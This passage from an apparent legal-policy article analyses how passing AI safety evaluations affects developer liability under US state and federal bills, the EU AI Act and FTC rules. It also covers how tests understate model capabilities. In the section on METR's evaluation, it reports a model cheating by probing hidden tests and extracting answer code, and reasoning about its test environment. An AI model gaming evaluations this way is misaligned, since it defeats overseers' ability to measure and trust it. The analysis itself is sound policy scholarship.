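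Amendments in August removed the commission and both kinds of standard but kept the clause. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it along with AB 1405, which, as CIO Dive reported, sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

### What the signed law provides

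The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, but may not agree to terms that link payment to the result. Each auditor must report yearly on its standards and methods.

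Under § 8898.4(a), a developer can release a model in California without any audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The word "solely" in that provision leaves a plaintiff free to argue that ignoring a well-known standard is one sign of carelessness among others. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and gives 1 January as the date the law takes effect.

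Section 8898.4(b) applies when someone sues a company over harm from AI that the company built, changed or used. If an auditor has carried out an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter", the court must treat that fact as "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The word "relevant" makes it hard for a California judge to exclude the audit as irrelevant, as the trial judge in *Sullivan* did with evidence about the scaffold. The phrase "not conclusive" prevents a developer from winning merely because it was audited. The clause probably changes little in negligence cases, since it matches the ordinary rule. It might matter more in a product liability claim, where the plaintiff could otherwise argue that the developer's diligence is irrelevant to whether the model was defective.

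Several questions remain about how the clause will work, and the last round of amendments made some of them harder:

- **Which standards count.** The July draft referred to standards that the commission had published. The final text refers to standards "identified" under the act, but the agency's task is to identify and consider existing standards when it writes criteria for auditors. A court may have to decide whether a standard that the agency merely considered is one that it identified.
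- **What the auditor examined.** The act defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model". An auditor could confirm that a developer has a testing procedure and follows it without running a single test on the model. The clause on lawsuits mentions only "an audit", so it may also reach audits that do test the model, but the definition suggests that many will not.
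- **What the auditor found.** The clause makes the performance of an audit relevant and doesn't mention the result. A developer that commissioned an audit and failed it could hardly expect the jury to hear only that it took place, so the findings will presumably come in too.

The clause also has little effect until the agency identifies some standards. If a developer is sued over an attack in 2027, there may not yet be an audit that qualifies, although the developer could still offer an audit as ordinary evidence of care.

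The act disclaims any state endorsement of a model, and the agency must display a similar statement on its website. The FDA gave Medtronic a similar warning when it cleared the pacemaker lead in *Lohr*. A plaintiff could cite the disclaimer if a developer presented an audit as official approval.

### A defense California has ruled out

California also enacted AB 316 in 2025, which takes one defense away from companies that build, modify or use AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises the bill as prohibiting a defendant from arguing that AI "autonomously caused harm" to the plaintiff.

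AB 316 leaves other defenses open. A developer may still argue that its model did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen what happened, or that someone else was at fault. A passed evaluation mainly helps with the foreseeability argument, so AB 316 does not reduce its value much. The difficult cases will be those where this argument overlaps with the one AB 316 bars, that the AI acted on its own. Suppose an AI agent did something its developer had tested for and never seen. The developer could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that a careful company would not have expected the agent to do it. The plaintiffs would reply that this is the barred argument in different words, and a judge would have to decide how much of it the jury could hear.

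### A shield for publishing reports: Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, which Illinois legislators considered in 2026, would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer did not cause it intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. No outside body would have to certify the model or judge the reports.

The shield covers only critical harm, which the bill defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a person did it. People hurt in a smaller incident could still sue for ordinary negligence, so a developer would be safer from lawsuits the more people its carelessness injured. A supporter could answer that only disasters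 on that scale threaten to bankrupt a developer. But Rose-Ackerman argued that companies that could not afford to pay should be regulated more closely, and SB 3444 would replace liability with only a duty to publish.

SB 3444's liability shield does not require a minimum quality of testing. A developer could give its model a few simple prompts, allow one attempt at each task, find no dangerous capability, and meet the publication requirement by accurately reporting all this. An expert who read the report would see that the test was weak, and in an ordinary negligence suit the report might be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Under SB 3444, it would prove only negligence, which would not be enough to hold the developer liable.

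A plaintiff could bring the quality of the test back into the case only by arguing that the developer was reckless. Broadly, a defendant is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and disregards it. Riegel Textile knew that newspaper passed the flammability test, and the Minnesota jury that punished the company found willful or reckless disregard. A developer that had seen its model complete an attack with better tools, and published only the weaker result, would be in a similar position. The shield would better protect a developer that never tried the better tools, which would be much harder to call reckless because it would have no contrary result to disregard.

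OpenAI initially supported SB 3444 but later changed its position. Anthropic opposed the bill, which has not become law. In May the Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Both companies publicly supported it, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis.

Anthropic's views on testing had also changed. According to the same analysis, in 2024 it favoured developing a system of outside testing gradually because it was not clear what standards would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for government power to block the release of unsafe models. The framework that Anthropic published alongside his essay would give outside evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and the evaluators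 would then publish their own view of whether the report's analysis was sound. Such a review would expose the weak test in the example above, but SB 3444 has nothing comparable.

### Bills in Congress

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. It covers AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use in serving clients. A developer would be immune from suits over errors in such use if it told professionals about known ways the model fails and published both a model card, which describes the model's training, testing and limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. A developer that engaged in reckless or deliberate misconduct would lose this protection.

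Lummis's approach assumes that an informed professional stands between the model and the client and can catch the model's mistakes. This justifies a shield better than publication alone does, because someone with a duty of care is supposed to read the developer's disclosures and act on them. But the approach works only if the disclosures are accurate, and a developer that tested its model poorly may sincerely report that it knows of no serious failures.

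Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in the AI LEAD Act of September 2025. Their bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would settle whether software is a product, which is still an open question in most states. A passed evaluation would have no special status. A developer could use it to argue that its design was reasonable, and the plaintiffs could respond with a better test. Congress has passed neither bill.

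A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, concerns audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, for comment before formal introduction. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year to verify their compliance with the act and assess how they handle risk. The Center would review the results and could refer violations to the Attorney General.

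The committee's summary of the draft contains no protection from damages suits, and private audits alone would not displace state law. That could change if Congress added a preemption clause. A clause that displaced only state AI statutes would still allow ordinary negligence claims, but one modelled on the medical device statute might block a claim that the developer should have tested better.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order does not itself bar injured people from suing. Negligence claims are also hard to challenge as AI regulation, because they rest on general principles that states apply to every industry.

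### The hospital case under three texts

How the patients' suit in the hospital case ends depends heavily on which text applies.

Under SB 813 as McNerney proposed it in March 2025, the developer would need a certificate from an MRO as well as the pass to use the defense. If the certificate was in force on the day of the attack, the patients' claims for physical injury would almost certainly fail, even if they proved that the MRO had accepted a weak test. Their remaining arguments would be that the criminal had used a newer version of the model that the certificate did not cover, or that the developer had deliberately hidden a failed test from the MRO. The defense covered only personal injury and property damage, so it would not block claims by patients whose records leaked but who were not hurt.

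The signed version of SB 813 doesn't directly affect this case, because the developer tested its own model and hired no auditor. The passed evaluation is ordinary evidence, and the jury decides what it proves. If the developer had also commissioned an audit under an identified standard, the jury would hear about it, and the patients could ask the auditor whether anyone had run the model with the tools a criminal would use. If the auditor had checked only that the developer followed its own testing procedure, the answer would be no, and the audit would be stronger evidence of good administration than of a safe model.

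Under SB 3444, the outcome would depend first on the number of victims. If the attack seriously injured 40 patients and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, the shield would not apply and the developer would face an ordinary negligence suit. If it seriously injured 150, the developer could try to claim the shield, and the patients would argue about who had carried out the attack. The harm would qualify if the model had planned and executed the intrusion largely by itself. If a criminal had directed each step, it would be much harder to describe the attack as the model's own conduct. If the harm did qualify, the developer's published reports would protect it unless it had been reckless, and running the legally required test, with no sign that the result was wrong, does not look reckless. To claim the shield, the developer could end up stressing how independently its model had acted,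 which AB 316 forbids a defendant to plead in California.

The table places each measure on the ladder of legal effects.

| Measure | Status in early October 2026 | What the developer would need | Effect in a damages suit | Could the patients attack the quality of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Superseded | A certificate in force at the time of the injury | Affirmative defense | Only as part of a claim of intentional misconduct |
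| SB 813, May 2025 version | Superseded | The same | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Yes |
| SB 813 as signed | Law | An audit under an identified standard | Evidence | Yes |
| AB 316 | Law | Not applicable | No effect on a pass; bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not enacted | Published reports, and no intent or recklessness | Safe harbor, for critical harms only | Only to show intent or recklessness |
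| RISE Act | Not enacted | Published model card and specification, and warnings to professionals | Safe harbor, for professional use only | Mainly to show recklessness or poor disclosure |
| AI LEAD Act | Not enacted | Not applicable | Evidence | Yes |

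## Passed evaluations as a defense against regulators

Passing an evaluation can protect a developer more against a regulator than against injured people who sue. In a damages suit, the jury decides whether the developer was careful. In an enforcement action, the regulator must show that the developer breached a particular legal duty, and if the duty was only to run a test, proof that the developer ran it may end the case. The strength of the defense therefore depends heavily on how the duty is worded. The European Union requires developers to test with state-of-the-art methods. California, New York and Illinois mainly require them to publish a policy on catastrophic risk and follow it, which leaves the quality of the testing largely up to the developers.

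### A duty to test and a duty to follow a policy

Suppose one statute requires developers to test with the best available methods, and another requires them to publish a testing policy and follow it. A developer's model passes an evaluation that allows one attempt at each task, when good testers would have allowed fifty. Under the first statute, a regulator could call an expert to testify that one attempt was too few, and the pass would be a poor defense. Under the second, the expert's opinion would be irrelevant if the developer had promised only one attempt in its policy.

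A careful developer can also violate the second statute. If its policy promised fifty attempts and its testers stopped at ten, it broke its own policy, even if the model passed and every competitor stopped at five. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the policy modest or vague. Publishing the policy creates the opposite incentive, since customers, journalists and rival researchers can read it and complain that it promises too little.

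### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to CIO Dive, it requires developers to publish a framework showing how they incorporated best practices and standards into their models. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company must follow the framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

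SB 53 does not specify the tools, the number of attempts or anything else about elicitation, so a large developer with a weak framework complies with this duty by following that framework. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and may seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the administrative duties it adds, including registration-style disclosures, named contacts and payments towards the cost of running the scheme. Its testing requirements resemble those in California's law, and neither law sets a level of elicitation. Neither state requires an outside audit of whether a developer complies.

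Illinois will require a developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which describes it as modelled largely on the other two laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere.

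According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, an Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are any material gaps. The company publishes a summary of the audit, and regulators receive a redacted version.

How much a clean audit protects the public may depend on what counts as a gap. If a gap is only a difference between what the framework promised and what the company did, an auditor would have to accept a policy of one attempt per task. If a gap can also be a difference between the framework and good practice, the auditor could object to the policy itself. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a provision of the act on published reports that hints at the narrower reading, since it encourages but does "not require[]" disclosures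 as good as the industry's best. That provision concerns disclosure, though, and auditors with reputations to protect may well read their task more broadly.

### How the EU regulates elicitation

The EU AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.

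Article 55 does not define the state of the art. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts at the Commission's request and published in July 2025, gives the detail. Its safety and security chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Examples include adjusting computing time, scaffolding and tools, and training the model further.

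At a minimum, testers must give the model the tools and integrations they expect it to have in use, and must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". In the hospital case, an American jury would have to decide whether reasonable care required tools as good as the criminal's. A developer that signed the Code may already have committed to using such tools.

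The developer could still argue that its test was adequate. It writes the risk scenarios itself, so it could describe a poorly equipped criminal and then match only that criminal's tools in the test. But the Code requires appropriate scenarios and should be interpreted in light of its purpose, and an unrealistically weak attacker would fit poorly with both. The pass would be a much better defense if the actual criminal had used a technique that nobody knew about when the developer ran the test.

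Other parts of the chapter deal with the practical causes of under-elicitation:

- **Time.** Evaluation teams need enough time to design, run and debug their tests. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Access and money.** Teams need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lowered the scores.
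- **Safety margins.** When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a developer must allow for the possibility that its tests understated the model.
- **Records.** The developer must give the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report that includes the relevant test results and explains how testers elicited the model. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

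A pass under the Code can also go out of date. A developer must revise its report if new tools or further training have materially changed what the model can do, or if testing methods have improved enough to cast doubt on the old result. For its most capable models, it must normally send an updated report every six months.

The Code also normally requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any, in which case the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. This second exception resembles the FDA's clearance of the pacemaker lead in *Lohr* and carries the same risk, because a model marketed before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without undergoing the Code's full assessment. But the Code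 is stricter than device clearance was. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Outsiders can now measure developers against the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the Code's standard, including whether they had varied the computing time allowed in tests. Public reports may leave out work that a developer did, so a comparison like this is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor testing.

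| Law | What a large developer must do | Level of elicitation | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | State of the art; the Code adds that testers must match likely attackers | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework | None set | No audit required |
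| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow its own framework | None set | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315, framework duties from 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow its own framework | None set | Annual compliance audit |

### What a developer gains by following the Code

A developer can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate that it has met Article 55, but the Code states among its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, would give more protection. A developer that follows one is presumed to have met the obligations it covers. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) called the Code a temporary tool for use until such standards are ready.

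Meeting a harmonised standard therefore has a stronger legal effect than following the Code, because it creates a presumption of compliance rather than only serving as evidence of it. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard covered how to record a test but not how to elicit the model's capabilities, the Commission could still object to weak elicitation.

The European Commission will also concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count the commitments they carried out as a reason to reduce a fine. A developer that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. The Commission has also promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways.

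A developer can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta said it would, according to PYMNTS, but it must then show by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the developer's measures with the Code's. It also warns that developers that don't sign may face more requests for information and model access. The Code may therefore influence what the Commission expects even from companies that rejected it.

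The Commission also says in its guidelines that, when enforcing the act, it will take into account that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. That would help a developer whose evaluator chose a reasonable method that others later abandoned, but it would help less if the developer chose the evaluator because its method was easy to pass.

### What the Commission can still do

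Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose one, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer whose model passed an evaluation that used the best available methods could argue that it was not negligent. But Article 101 also allows fines for refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation and for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, so a developer whose model passed an adequate test could still be fined for misreporting it.

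The European Commission does not have to accept the developer's result, because it can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months.

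In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the evidence at first sight shows a violation. In the hospital case, the Commission could run the model with the criminal's tools and, if the attack worked, use the result as evidence that the original test fell short. Passing that test would not prevent this, though the Commission might look elsewhere first because of it.

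Closing a case does not give the developer lasting protection, because the Commission can reopen it if the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. In *Garcia*, by contrast, a drug company could keep its immunity unless the federal government had found fraud. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct, or from the end of continuing conduct, to impose a fine. The period restarts when the Commission takes steps such as requesting access to the model, up to a limit of ten years plus any time a court spends reviewing the decision.

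These powers will matter only if the Commission has people skilled at eliciting a frontier model's capabilities. A regulator with weaker elicitation skills than the developer might only reproduce the developer's passing result. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and change how it recruits, warning that the best candidates would otherwise go elsewhere.

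### Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado both enacted defenses that apply only in actions brought by the state. The Texas defense has been in force since January 2026, but Colorado repealed its version before it took effect.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. A company also has a defense if it discovered the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through an internal review, provided in the case of a review that it substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

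This defense rewards a company for finding a problem, so a pass does not trigger it. A developer whose test shows nothing wrong has discovered no violation, and it cannot base the defense on that test if the attorney general later finds one. Testing harder makes a company more likely to find a violation in time to use the defense, so the company has a reason to avoid under-elicitation that the California and Illinois approach does not provide. The defense probably matters little in the hospital case, however, because the developer did not intend to help anyone commit a crime and so probably did not violate the Texas act.

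Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems, for example in hiring or lending. In a lawsuit by the attorney general, a court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements and the attorney general's rules. The law also gave companies a defense if they found a violation, for example through adversarial testing, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a comparable one. This defense was narrower than Texas's because it required companies to fix the violation as well as find it.

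No court ever applied the presumption. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to strike down the law as unconstitutional. On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

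Governor Jared Polis signed the law replacing Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the new law drops the required impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, so the old presumption no longer has a duty to apply to. The new law governs automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, mainly through disclosure and record-keeping requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

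Even the new law's future is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that xAI had 28 days after the repeal to extend its suit to the replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using recognised governance frameworks to show reasonable care. That seems sensible, because a company can still offer such evidence in an ordinary negligence suit, but the statute no longer gives it any specified legal effect.

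### When a pass becomes a deceptive claim

A developer that exaggerates what passing an evaluation means can break the law even if it met every testing requirement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if the company says that tests prove the claim, it needs to have tests that prove it.

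Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, and independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence. A high score on one kind of text did not justify a claim about text in general. Similarly, if a model passes an evaluation that used simple tools, that does not justify a claim about what a criminal with better tools could do with it.

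State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer protection laws. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any violation. Because the case settled, no court decided how a company should measure such a rate.

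California has a more specific rule for frontier developers. SB 53 prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer announced that its model could not help with cyberattacks after giving it a few simple prompts, the attorney general could argue that no reasonable developer would draw that conclusion from that test. SB 53 does not specify how rigorously developers must test, but it could indirectly penalise those that test weakly and claim too much.

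A report can also mislead by omission. If a developer published a pass but left out a second run in which the model completed an attack, each sentence in its report might be true, but a reader would get a false impression of what the developer knew.

The FTC's deception rules protect people who rely on a company's claims, and the hospital's patients may never have heard of the model. The agency would still have to focus on the developer's customers and show that the safety claim mattered to them. That should be easier when a developer advertises its test results to hospitals, banks or government buyers than when it reports them in a long technical document that few customers read. A finding of deception would not win the patients' suit, but the evidence behind it could help them prove that the developer knew its test was weak.

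Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported that the inquiry had already been under way for weeks (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026). It may or may not examine how developers describe their evaluations, and an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. As of early October 2026, neither the FTC nor any state appears to have publicly penalised a frontier developer for overstating the result of a capability evaluation.

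A developer is safest if it describes the test precisely. For example, regulators would find it hard to call a statement deceptive if it truthfully says that the model failed 40 listed tasks, with named tools and one attempt at each, and the developer has no contrary result.

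## How a test can understate a model, and how that would be proved in court

Testers can get very different scores from one model by changing the software around it, the time it gets for a task or the way they mark its answers. A developer can therefore truthfully report a pass that reveals little about what the model would do for a well-equipped criminal. To win a negligence suit, injured people would have to show that a careful developer would have tested more thoroughly, that such testing would have found the danger, and that the developer would then have acted differently.

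### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

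The headline figures come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison. The last column shows roughly how much less each run cost on the Provider Adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $8,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $19,200 |
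| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $21,900 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $28,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $16,900 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $26,300 |

A tester who chose the Standard harness and low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could complete almost the whole set. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting. In a negligence suit, a developer would have little excuse for omitting a precaution that saved money.

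ARC Prize does not treat the lower scores as mistakes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so its scores can be used to compare models. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A test for dangerous capabilities needs to measure this, since a criminal will use whatever features are available.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores on the benchmark had puzzled the company. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the scores tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI had an interest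 in finding a higher score, but the organisers' later runs with Astra support its explanation.

Scores also mislead when people compare results from different harnesses. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison. A jury could easily make the same mistake if a witness compared two models without explaining how testers ran each one.

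### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, then estimated the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

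Sol often cheated. On one task it hid code in its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same harness, and the estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

- If METR counted them as failures, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
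- If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but this test did not establish it, and part of the evidence came from the developer.

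The scoring problem could be worse in a test of cyberattack skills. A model that breaks the rules of a test to read hidden files is doing something close to hacking. If the testers mark that as a failure, the model's score could fall because it has the ability they are testing for.

Neither example measured a model's ability to harm anyone directly. The bug-hunting experiment by Riegler and colleagues comes closer to the hospital case, but much of its result came from components they built by hand, so it shows what a skilled person can build around a weak model. It does not show how far a test of a frontier model would understate the risk.

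### Where the gap comes from

The harness accounts for most of the gap in Astra's case because it determined how much earlier reasoning the model could reuse. In other tests, weak prompts or missing tools can have a similar effect. Computing time also mattered, but less. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. On the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affected the score. A tester who raised the effort setting without changing the harness would still have missed more than a third of the available score.

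Safety refusals can hide a model's abilities too, although a criminal may get past a refusal by rewording the request. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

Short deadlines make all these problems worse, which is why the EU's Code of Practice suggests a minimum period for most evaluations.

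Finally, people keep learning how to use a model after its release. OpenAI published its finding about the two settings roughly a month after METR's evaluation of Sol, and the improvement required no change to the model. The date of such a discovery would matter in court, because a developer can fairly be blamed for using a poor harness when a better one was available, but it is harder to blame it for missing a technique that someone invented six months later. Injured people might still argue that the developer should have tested again once the technique became known.

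### Showing that a careful developer would have tested harder

In the hospital case, the patients would have a stronger argument if they named a specific flaw in the testing, such as discarding the model's reasoning between requests, and showed that the alternative was known and affordable. A general complaint about weak testing would not be enough. Testers can always try another prompt or attempt, so the developer would reply that no amount of testing could satisfy its critics.

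Published guidance could help prove that a test understated a model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, already have some legal force because American courts ask whether conduct was reasonable, not just whether it was common. But that framework covers risk management in general, so it won't help a jury decide which harness a test should have used. The elicitation guides from the UK AI Security Institute and the International Network would be more useful because they name specific techniques.

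The developer's own practice may be even better evidence. Suppose its marketing staff used an advanced harness to show how well the model writes software, while its safety staff used a plain one for the cyberattack test. The developer could not then say that the better harness was unknown or too expensive. It might answer that the law prescribed the plain harness, and that answer would carry some weight if a regulator had chosen that harness after studying the alternatives. If the law had only set a minimum, the jury could still ask why the developer did no more.

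### Showing that a harder test would have found the danger

The attack would be the patients' best evidence of what the model could do. If the criminal used the model through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show each request and answer. If the developer had published the model's weights, the criminal could have run it on a private computer. Ramakrishnan points out that victims would then find it harder to prove which model the criminal had used, and that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose publishing the weights, the riskier form of release.

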